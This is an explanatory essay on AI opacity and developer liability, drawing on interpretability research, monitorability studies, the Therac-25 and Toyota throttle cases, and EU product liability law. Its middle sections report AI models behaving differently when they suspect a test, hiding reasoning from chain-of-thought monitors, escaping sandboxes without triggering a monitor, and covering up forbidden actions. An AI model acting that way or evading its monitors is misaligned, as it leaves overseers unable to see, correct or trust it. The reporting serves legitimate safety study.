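The best-known case of using a model's internals to foresee its behaviour is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Henry reports that the unmodified model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80 per cent of them that it suspected a test. Suppressing some of the internal patterns linked to this suspicion raised the rate of misbehaviour to 8 or 9 per cent, though for most patterns it stayed between 0 and 5 per cent. Steering the model along random patterns did not reduce its stated suspicion or increase its misbehaviour.

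By the 3/n rule, 100 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. Some of the steered versions misbehaved 8 or 9 per cent of the time, so the internal evidence changed the forecast in a way that the test results could not have. But those rates come from an altered model in artificial scenarios, and they do not show how often the unaltered model misbehaves in real use. Even the worst steered version misbehaved no more often than Sonnet 4.5's predecessor, whose rate was about 11 per cent.

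Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a model deliberately made to misbehave. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than agents with other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had corrupted the model.

Foresight has the weakest record of the three. In these studies, researchers corrected a misleading test or found a planted fault. They did not use a model's internals to predict a kind of failure no one had yet seen, then wait to see whether it occurred. Lindsey says Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability for several things, including anticipating how training will shape a model's conduct.

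### Google DeepMind's turn to "pragmatic interpretability"

Two of the leading laboratories have changed the aims of their interpretability teams. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now picks problems that matter for safety and measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks where success would be evidence of getting closer to the final goal. The paper's leading example of useful work is the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

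One reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, hoping for a readable version of any activation. It judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few features, and the scores improved. Nanda and colleagues now say they did not know what those scores meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody could say how much a somewhat smaller error improved understanding of a model.

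Nanda and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task. They predicted that if sparse features correspond to real concepts, a classifier built on them should depend less on accidents of its training data and so work better on unfamiliar data. This mostly turned out to be false. Results were similarly poor when researchers used the features to make a model unlearn something. The failure on unfamiliar data matters more for the opacity premise, because a maker who wants to foresee harm needs descriptions that stay accurate in situations nobody has examined. Nanda and colleagues still find sparse autoencoders useful for finding things that researchers were not looking for.

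Some researchers think the change is a mistake. One commenter on the post argued that nobody can say in advance how an important breakthrough will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to do so. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers will now keep methods that beat simpler techniques on some measure, whether or not those methods produce understanding. It adds that natural language autoencoders can produce made-up descriptions of a model's thoughts, and that nobody can trace a given description to the part of the activity that led to it. If these critics are right, laboratories could become better at catching misbehaviour without becoming better at predicting it.

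### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's team, which had done more than any other to promote full understanding as a goal, described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey says the team has moved over the past year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable.

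Most of Lindsey's reasons concern what the company needs now. Its models have attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so it has to find out why and explain this to the public. The team also worries that people will learn less from a model's answers and written reasoning as more of its thinking goes unwritten. Inspecting internal activity is therefore more urgent than it was when the team began its long-term programme. Despite the change, the team continues its basic research into how models think and how they generalize from their training.

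### Out of reach or only slow?

These announcements are good evidence that nobody will fully understand a frontier model soon. Both teams had better access to such models than almost anyone else, and both had reason to hope their earlier programmes would succeed. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, has been blunter than the other team. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead. *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as seeing no realistic world in which researchers understand enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

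They are much weaker evidence that full understanding is impossible. A team that needs results within 18 months would set aside a ten-year project even if it were sure to succeed. The negative results with sparse autoencoders are stronger evidence, but they concern one method, and Cammarata argues that researchers can do without it because the neurons are readable as they are. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with time and investment. Neither laboratory offers an argument from principle comparable to the proofs about circuit discovery.

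For a company selling models today, though, slow progress may have the same effect as none. Suppose researchers needed five years to explain a model completely, and its maker replaced it after one. They would finish explaining each model four years after it had left the market. Some of what they learned would apply to later models, but the maker could not be sure which parts. A defender of the opacity premise can therefore accept that full understanding is possible and still say that makers never have it when they need it. This reply does not work against the weak reading, which requires knowing only the kinds of harm and their rough frequency, because a maker could learn these in much less than five years.

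### What partial explanations leave out

Barez and colleagues survey whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and their conclusion is cautious. They write that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. The open problems they list include incompleteness, scale, generalization to new situations and resistance to attack. They also warn that what they call the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, may widen as models grow.

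Scale is a particular problem with agents. An attribution graph explains only one token. At three hours for every 30 words, roughly Anthropic's 2025 estimate, an agent's log of 30,000 words would take 3,000 hours to analyze, or about a year and a half of full-time work. Automation will reduce that time. But even someone with a correct explanation of every token would have to find the few that mattered, such as those in a note the agent wrote on its first day and misread on its third.

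Barez and colleagues also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of interpretability. Suppose auditors find the neurons that make a model refuse requests for poisons, confirm that switching them off stops the refusals, and report that the safeguard works. They may not have noticed that these neurons hardly respond to requests in Welsh. Without the report, the developer might have tested more languages, but it trusts the report and releases the model.

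If the auditors were competent and the method was widely respected, the developer's mistake might be reasonable, and nobody would be to blame for the poisoning that follows. A tool that is usually right can therefore create a responsibility gap. Developers can reduce this risk by using explanations to decide what to test first, but never to justify stopping.

### Models that write down less of their reasoning

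Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Reading this text has been the easiest way to find out what a model is doing. According to Henry, OpenAI believes that its system for monitoring such text would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face if it had been running in July. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

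*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, UK AISI and other organisations, recommended investing in monitoring models' written reasoning but warned that it might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that models had little control over what their written reasoning showed. But by September, safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

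UK AISI published its own measurements in December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the Institute had anticipated. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. The site also reports that recent models were better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

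The Institute also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, or isolated environments, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. That figure excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64 per cent of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats oversight as more important than ever because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended.

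OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) traces part of the decline to the ordinary improvement of models. Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity. If the model gave the correct tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicts tokens better has a lower perplexity. The researchers found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training can reason better without writing anything down, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Later stages of training can give models more control over what they write. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor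 through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the same correlation and asks all the leading laboratories to publish theirs.

A plausible explanation is that much of the text a model learns to predict gives an answer without the working. A model can predict that answer well only if it does some of the working internally. Better prediction, measured as lower perplexity, is a central aim of training, so developers are unlikely to give it up to keep models readable.

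Further training may partly restore a model's monitorability after it has declined. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for written reasoning that carries information about its final output. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for instance because the models had been trained to shorten it or to deceive a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. It is unclear whether this would work on a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything.

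Opacity can therefore grow while interpretability improves. Suppose a model does 20 per cent of its reasoning silently and researchers can read a tenth of that, leaving 18 per cent of the total unread. If the next model does 60 per cent silently and researchers can read three tenths of that, the unread share rises to 42 per cent, even though their tools have become three times as good. Matthias wrote as if opacity were a fixed property of neural networks, and most of his critics have assumed that it can only shrink. The evidence from 2026 fits neither view. It also strengthens the case for holding developers responsible, because a company that knows how lower perplexity affects monitorability has chosen to accept that effect. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, insist that progress in capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI.

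### Observations that would count against the premise

Correct predictions of failures that nobody had seen, made from a model's internals before release, would be the most direct evidence that the opacity premise is losing its force. A developer could look for them as follows:

1. Before release, a team with access to the internals writes down which kinds of failure it expects, under what conditions and how often.
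2. A second team does the same using only ordinary tests.
3. After release, people who have not seen either list record the failures that occur.
4. The developer publishes both lists with the record.

Suppose that the first team predicts 20 kinds of failure, that 15 of them occur, and that users run into 10 others. The team was then right about 75 per cent of its predictions and foresaw 60 per cent of the failures that occurred. If the second team foresaw 56 per cent, the internals added almost nothing. If it foresaw 20 per cent, interpretability gave the developer a good deal of type-level foresight that testing did not. The 10 failures that the first team missed would matter as much as the 15 it predicted, especially if they were the dangerous ones.

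Blind audits could show how far a clean report can be trusted. Auditors would examine a set of models, some with planted faults, without knowing how many were faulty. If they declared 2 of 50 faulty models safe, a developer would at least know how often auditors miss faults of that kind. The result would be more convincing if the people planting the faults kept inventing new ones.

To refute the premise, the predictions would have to stay accurate when the developer applied the same method to the next model, and the share of reasoning that nobody can read would have to stop growing. If teams with access to the internals did no better than ordinary testers over several generations of models, the best chance of refuting the premise would have failed, and makers would have to rely on testing for whatever foresight they have.

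## How investigators and courts treated software that nobody fully understood

For decades, makers of ordinary software have relied on tests that could not cover every combination of events. Although people wrote every line of these programs, sometimes nobody could say afterwards why one had failed, and injured people sued anyway. Two of the best-documented cases concern the Therac-25, a radiation machine, and the electronic throttle in Toyota cars.

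### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with a beam of electrons. For tumours near the skin, magnets spread the electrons over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, the machine fired a current about 100 times stronger at a target to produce X-rays, and a filter absorbed most of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the strong current came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient would get a massive overdose.

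The previous model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which worked even if the computer failed. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that one person wrote that software over several years, with very little documentation and some routines from older machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

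Eleven hospitals and clinics installed the machine, and six patients received massive overdoses. A normal single treatment is about 200 rads.

| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | AECL's first response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he asked about was impossible |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Suspected a faulty switch on the turntable |
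| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | unknown | Wrote that neither the machine nor its operator could have caused the injury |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Said an overdose was impossible and that it knew of no others |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | up to 25,000 | Could not reproduce the fault until the hospital explained how |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Checked the hardware for a week, then found an error in the software |

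In February 1986, AECL wrote to Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then it had investigated one in Hamilton, and the patient in Marietta had sued. It had also told hospitals that its new turntable switches made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, although it never confirmed that a switch had caused the Hamilton overdose. Yakima's physicist later said that the staff had not suspected an overdose because of this claim. The staff's ignorance seems blameless, but AECL had helped to cause it.

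AECL could see the danger without knowing the mechanism behind it. After the Hamilton overdose, the Canadian radiation authority and a consultant to the clinic both recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position, but AECL did not fit one until after the sixth overdose.

### Two errors in the code

Fritz Hager, the physicist at the Tyler hospital, worked out how to reproduce the fault there with the help of the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. Leveson and Turner reconstruct what happened inside the program:

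1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, filled in the rest of the form and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The program recorded that she had finished.
2. The program began to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. Because one instruction was in the wrong place, it checked for changes only at the start of this period.
3. She moved the cursor back up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons, and returned to the bottom before the eight seconds were over.
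4. One part of the program registered the change and turned the turntable to the electron position. Another part had already chosen the settings for X-rays and missed the change. Nothing in the program compared the two.

When the operator started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The dose it displayed was far too low because the radiation had overwhelmed its sensors. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to continue, and the patient received a second burst. Leveson's *Medical Devices* reports that she had learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

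The last overdose had a different cause. While the machine was being set up, the program added 1 to a counter several hundred times, and it checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. The counter could hold numbers only up to 255, so every 256th step returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. In January 1987, the operator in Yakima pressed a button at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. AECL fixed the error by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding 1.

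The Therac-20 also contained the error behind the Tyler overdoses. At a teaching centre in Chicago, one machine's fuses blew whenever new students began practising on it. A physicist there traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the form. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because separate circuits kept the beam from turning on.

The FDA reached a similar conclusion in February 1987, when one of its directors wrote that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. The FDA therefore demanded hardware protection as well as corrections to the code. AECL added a circuit that shut the beam off after a single abnormal pulse, whatever the software did. AECL's reviewers later inspected the code that spread the beam and selected its energy, and found no errors. But the code was too complex for them to trust their inspection, so AECL fitted independent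 interlocks for those functions too.

The patient in Marietta and the family of the last patient in Yakima settled their lawsuits out of court. In another suit, the parties settled before the lawyers could question the programmer. AECL's employees could tell the lawyers almost nothing about this person. All three suits therefore ended without a judgment about who was at fault.

### Treating bugs as nobody's fault

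In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 to explain why people so rarely have to answer for harm that computers cause. She described four barriers to accountability: many people contribute to a program, so none of them seems responsible for it; people treat bugs as inevitable; they blame the computer; and companies claim ownership of software but refuse liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits these barriers.

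Of Nissenbaum's arguments, the one about bugs bears most directly on opacity. She rejected the conclusion that nobody is to blame for the harm an error causes, as if it were storm damage, even though programmers are right that every large program contains errors. She wanted an explicit standard of care, which would help separate errors that good practice would have prevented from those that remain despite everyone's best efforts.

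Leveson and Turner start from the same fact and conclude that it gives makers more responsibility. "There is always another software bug", they write, so nobody should build a machine in which a single bug can kill. A maker who knows that errors will remain can foresee this type of failure, even without knowing where the errors are. Handwritten code is also not always as traceable as Matthias assumed, since nobody ever established which errors caused the first three Therac-25 overdoses.

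Machine learning developers can make a version of the same excuse by describing any wrong output as ordinary statistical error. Here too, knowing that a model will sometimes be wrong is a reason to limit what a wrong output can do.

### Toyota and the NASA study

Around 2002, Toyota began replacing the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine with sensors and software in many of its models. Complaints about cars that sped up on their own rose by 400 per cent after the change, according to Claims Journal's *Toyota Acceleration Defect Caused Deaths and Injury, Lawyer Says* (2013). Investigators found two mechanical causes: floor mats that trapped the pedal, and pedals that stuck. Toyota paid a fine of nearly $16.4 million for reporting the problems late, according to Edmunds' *NASA Says Vehicle Electronic Throttles Safe*.

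In 2014, Toyota settled a criminal case for $1.2 billion and admitted that it had misled the public about floor mats and pedals. The case is evidence about the company's honesty but not about its software.

The US road safety regulator asked NASA engineers to find out whether the electronics could be the cause. After ten months, they reported in February 2011 that they had found no evidence of this. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, went further and declared that no electronic cause existed, "Period," according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*.

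NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* accepts that no reasonable amount of testing or analysis can prove such a complex system free of errors, and that finding no proof against the system does not clear it. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later agreed that the regulator had been justified in closing its inquiry, but said that electronic or software causes could not be excluded. Likewise, the maker of an AI model that has passed every test still cannot rule out faults in it.

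### The expert evidence in *Bookout v. Toyota*

In 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in a 2005 Toyota Camry when, by her account, the car would not slow down. It ran down the exit ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. The 2013 trial was the first in which the injured side centred such a case on the electronics, according to *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout* by Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy that has long criticized Toyota.

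The main software witness, Michael Barr, had spent about 18 months with a team of engineers studying Toyota's code in a secure room in Maryland. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe 24 small programs, or tasks, that were all supposed to run continuously. Flipping one bit of memory, from 0 to 1 or back, could stop a task. One task, called Task X in the slides, calculated how far to open the throttle. If it stopped, the throttle could stay open whatever the driver did with the accelerator pedal.

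Toyota had built in safeguards, but Barr argued that they were badly designed. All five of the main fail-safe modes ran inside Task X, so they stopped when it did. A timer that was supposed to restart the computer after a failure could not detect the loss of most tasks. A separate chip monitored the main processor, but if the driver was already braking when Task X stopped, the chip acted only after the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car. In a road test, the car accelerated from 68 to more than 90 miles an hour over 30 seconds, and no safeguard acted.

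Because these tests began with a task already stopped, they show what would follow from such a failure but not how often it happens on the road. Barr also could not test every possibility. Each of the 24 tasks can be running or stopped, which gives 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) combinations, and each task can stop in thousands of different circumstances.

Much of the evidence concerned how Toyota had written and checked the software. Barr counted more than 80,000 violations of MISRA-C, a recognised set of rules for carmakers' programs in the language C. He also found that the code broke at least 32 per cent of Toyota's own rules. Toyota had no system for tracking bugs, and it had never reviewed the software on the monitoring chip or had a copy of it. Sixty-seven functions scored above 50 on a standard measure of complexity, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no decisions in a function plus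 one. Barr called functions that scored above 50 untestable.

Barr also questioned how much NASA's engineers had been able to examine. They had not received the monitoring chip's code. Toyota had told them that the program used 41 per cent of one area of memory, but Barr calculated that it could use 94 per cent. An overflow there could corrupt the data that kept the tasks running. NASA also believed that the processor's memory could detect and correct flipped bits, but Barr says it could not.

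Philip Koopman, an engineer who also testified for the injured side, said that Toyota had designed the car with a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone makes the whole system dangerous. He added that every car built to the design had the same weakness (transcript published by Safety Research & Strategies, 2013). On this evidence, Toyota was at fault before any particular car accelerated.

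Toyota denied that the throttle was defective. One of its engineers, questioned before the trial, said that all software has bugs and that what matters is whether a bug is important, which is a version of the excuse Nissenbaum had described. Barr could not identify the defect in Bookout's car with certainty, because restarting the engine erased any trace of a stopped task. He thought it more likely than not that Task X had stopped, since witnesses described a driver using the brakes and inspectors had found no mechanical problem.

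The jury awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and the same amount to Schwarz's family. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* shows that the jurors found for Bookout on product liability but rejected her deceit claim. They also found that Toyota had acted in reckless disregard of her rights, though not with malice. The next day, before the jury could decide on punitive damages, Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum. Toyota had won three earlier jury trials over unintended acceleration, but the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013) notes that none had involved the software defect that Barr described.

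### Proving a defect that nobody has pinpointed

A federal court in California had faced a case with no identified cause a few weeks earlier. In 2009 Ida St. John, aged 83, was waiting at a stop sign outside a school in Georgia in another 2005 Camry. She testified that the car shot forward when she lifted her foot from the brake, and that braking again did nothing. The car crossed the school yard and hit a brick column.

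The experts on St. John's side had trouble identifying the error. Barr submitted a report on what he called a "full throttle bug", but Judge Selna struck it out because, according to OC Weekly, it came four months after the deadline. Toyota asked him to dismiss the whole case. In *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, Selna (2013) acknowledged that no single expert had shown that an identified defect caused the crash. "This is not dispositive", he wrote, because the law did not require the plaintiff to identify a specific defect. A jury could believe St. John's account and infer from it and the design evidence that the car was defective.

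He let the claims that the design was defective and that Toyota had failed to warn drivers go to trial. He dismissed the claim of a manufacturing defect, which is a flaw in a particular car that departs from its design. This division suits software, since every copy has the same errors. It also suits AI models, since every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same flaws.

Selna's ruling decided only that a jury could hear the case, and it depended on a witness who described what the car had done. A later case shows how much harder it is to rely on statistics. In *Djemil v. Tesla, Inc* (2023), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, the plaintiffs presented expert evidence that Teslas accelerate unexpectedly more often than other cars. The court held that this could not show that their own car had done so, and their case did not reach a jury.

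One can see why such evidence is tempting. Suppose that a new throttle multiplies the number of unexplained accelerations by R and that nothing else changes. The share of accelerations in the new cars that would not have happened with the old throttle is then

(R − 1) / R

The 400 per cent rise in complaints about Toyotas corresponds to R = 5, which gives a share of 80 per cent, well above the "more likely than not" standard of a civil court. But complaints are an imperfect measure of how often cars accelerated on their own. News reports may have prompted drivers to complain about events they would once have ignored, and some drivers who thought they were braking had probably pressed the wrong pedal. If publicity alone had tripled the complaints, R would be only 5/3, and the share would fall to 40 per cent.

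### Fault without a known error

People who think responsibility never required knowing the mechanism can cite both cases, as they can cite drugs. AECL removed safeguards, left software out of its safety analysis and told hospitals that injuries that had already happened were impossible. If Barr was right, Toyota ignored recognised rules and put its safeguards where the failure they were meant to catch would disable them. None of these charges depends on knowing which error hurt a particular person, and the companies could have avoided all of them with knowledge they already had.

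The courts' decisions support this lesson less firmly than the investigations do. A maker can lose a product liability claim without having been careless, and in St. John's case Selna dismissed the separate negligence claim. The clearest finding of fault is the Oklahoma jury's "reckless disregard", but the verdict form had no question about which conduct the jurors meant. One of Bookout's lawyers thought the skid marks were important, saying in a November report by Safety Research & Strategies (2013) that they proved she had been braking and that Toyota could not explain them away.

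The settlement also meant that no appeal court ruled on whether Barr's evidence was good enough. Other courts do not have to follow an Oklahoma jury's verdict, and developers cannot learn from an undisclosed agreement what should have been done. None of these cases decided whether an individual deserved blame, the question that concerned Matthias.

### What "bad process" means for a trained model

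Some of the charges against AECL and Toyota would apply to an AI developer almost unchanged. A hospital that lets a model control a drug pump can fit the pump with a limit that the model cannot override. The hospital does not need to understand the model to do this, just as the Chicago centre did not need to know about the error in the Therac-20 for the machine's circuits to work. A developer who hears of several similar injuries should investigate them even if its engineers think the model could not have caused them, and it should find the cause before announcing a repair. A model retrained until it answers one dangerous prompt correctly may still fail when the same request is worded differently, much as AECL's new switches left the software errors in place.

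Barr's objection to putting the safeguards inside Task X also applies when one AI model checks another. Suppose a model issues a harmful command in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and a second model checks its commands and misses 1 in 100 of the harmful ones. If their mistakes are independent, 1 in 100,000 tasks ends in harm. But if the checker is a copy of the first model and misses 90 in 100 of the harmful commands, 90 in 100,000 tasks end in harm. A developer who assumed independence without testing it would be making the kind of mistake Koopman described.

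Other parts of the evidence have no obvious counterpart in a trained model. AECL could correct the counter by changing one instruction, and Barr could count violations of MISRA-C, because people had written the code and agreed on rules for writing it. An expert won't find a misplaced instruction in a model's weights, and no coding standard applies to them. The expert would have to examine how the developer chose its data, what it tested and how it responded to failures. Developers write most of the records of this work themselves, so a careless developer may leave little to examine. Barr criticized Toyota for not logging errors, and a court could treat missing logs as a separate fault. European law goes further in some cases and lets courts presume that a product was defective.

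Experts also agree less about what counts as good practice for a trained model. One might tell a jury that a thousand tests were enough and another that a million were too few, and the jury would have no accepted rule for deciding between them.

Even clear carelessness may not have caused the harm. Suppose a medical model gives a fatal answer once in 10,000 uses, and its developer skipped a planned test of 3,000 trials. The chance that the test would have revealed the failure is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. A court that asks whether the omission more likely than not led to a patient's death would have to answer no. If the plan had called for 10,000 trials, the chance would have been about 63 per cent, and the court would answer yes. So the rarer the failure, the harder it is to blame a death on a missing test. A missing safeguard is much easier to connect with the harm. For example,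 a dose limit on a drug pump would have stopped an overdose whatever went wrong inside the model.

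## The development-risks defence and the rising standard of care

Grünenthal could say in its defence that few drug companies of the 1950s tested their products on pregnant animals. Drug companies no longer have that excuse, because the whole industry adopted such tests after thalidomide. Legal duties grow with knowledge in this way, so better interpretability and evaluation could remove excuses for AI developers long before anyone fully understands a model.

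Under European product liability law, producers must pay for damage from defective products even if they were careful. New knowledge mainly narrows one of their defences, the development-risks defence. In American negligence law, new knowledge instead raises the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects of a reasonable firm in the defendant's position.

### What the European defence covers

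European law first made producers strictly liable for defective products in 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces that law for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It makes clear that software is a product, and it treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer even if customers only use the system over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires.

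Article 11 exempts a producer who proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* describes this defence as one of the pillars of product liability law. It is meant to keep producers from giving up on new products for fear of dangers that nobody could have found. According to the preamble to the EU Directive, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the producer actually knew, so a new firm with three engineers faces the same test as the largest laboratory.

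Under the 1985 law, only knowledge available when the product went into circulation counted. The new defence also refers to the period in which the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Suppose a company releases a medical chatbot in January 2027. In June, researchers publish a way to find a dangerous flaw in it, and in September the flaw injures a patient. Under the old rule, the company could defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the flaw in January. Under the new one, that probably isn't enough if the company could still have updated the chatbot. The company might argue that it is enough because the new Directive joins the two times with "or", but one passage of the preamble mentions only the period of control, which counts against that argument.

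The preamble also covers the machines that worried Matthias most, those that keep learning after they are sold. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It also cannot avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale, if software within the manufacturer's control caused the defect.

Member states may exclude the defence and hold producers liable even for defects nobody could have discovered. Luxembourg and Finland had done so by 2001. Under the old law, Spain excluded it for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. States that want to keep such rules must notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may introduce new ones only for specific categories of product, and only if the exclusion is proportionate and serves the public interest. A government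 could therefore try to remove the defence for some kinds of AI system.

All 27 states must also have their national laws in force by 9 December, and in the summer many were far from ready. In June, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that Hungary had finished its law, which limits the defence for pharmaceuticals, while Austria had not yet published a draft. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the Directive against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

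### Knowledge within a producer's reach

The European Court of Justice limited the relevant knowledge to what was accessible in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Under Britain's version of the defence, the test was whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission complained that this turned strict liability into ordinary negligence, because a producer could point to the usual precautions in its industry. The court dismissed the complaint, partly because the Commission could not name a British judgment that read the law this way.

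In doing so, however, the court explained that under this defence the law presumes a producer knows the most advanced accessible science of the time, even if that science goes beyond the industry's practices and safety standards. The court's adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, had illustrated the accessibility condition with a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal that never leaves the region. A European producer could not reasonably be expected to know of that work.

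Most AI safety research appears online in English, so it is plainly accessible. The harder cases today involve research that companies keep secret. If one laboratory finds a way to detect a dangerous flaw and tells nobody, its competitors can probably still use the defence. The laboratory itself could hardly claim that its own discovery was inaccessible, but the court left national judges to decide difficult questions about accessibility.

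### Infected blood and known risks

The most useful precedent for AI is the High Court of Justice's *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), in which 114 people sued in England because transfusions or blood products had infected them with hepatitis C. *The Hepatitis C case*, a summary by the law firm CMS, calls it the first major British decision on strict liability.

Doctors had known since the 1970s that transfusions sometimes passed on "non-A, non-B hepatitis", a form caused by neither the A nor the B virus. Scientists identified the virus only in the late 1980s, and British blood centres did not routinely screen for it until September 1991. Until then, the blood service knew that some of its bags were infected but not which ones. It argued that the development-risks defence applied because nobody could have found the defect in the particular bag that infected a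 patient.

Mr Justice Burton disagreed. A producer who knows of a risk and keeps supplying the product bears that risk, even if it cannot tell which items are affected. The defence covers unknown dangers, and a danger stops being unknown once information about it is accessible. A fault that affects only some items may therefore qualify for the defence the first time it appears, but not once it is known.

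In the terms used for AI, Burton held that type-level foresight is enough to defeat the defence. Matthias had dismissed statistics about how often lifts go wrong because they do not predict which ride will fail. By Burton's reasoning, a manufacturer with such statistics cannot rely on the defence. This foresight does not require knowing the mechanism. In Burton's case, doctors recognised the risk before they had identified the virus.

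The ruling concerned compensation, and the claimants did not accuse the blood service of negligence, so Burton did not decide whether anyone deserved blame. Other courts have read the defence more generously. In 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted it for blood infected with HIV, because no available test could have detected the virus in that donation. Later English judges have disagreed with parts of Burton's account of what makes a product defective, and courts in EU member states do not have to follow his ruling.

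### A model known to make things up

Language models sometimes generate made-up facts in a confident tone. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. Developers warn users about the problem, and researchers have published a great deal about it.

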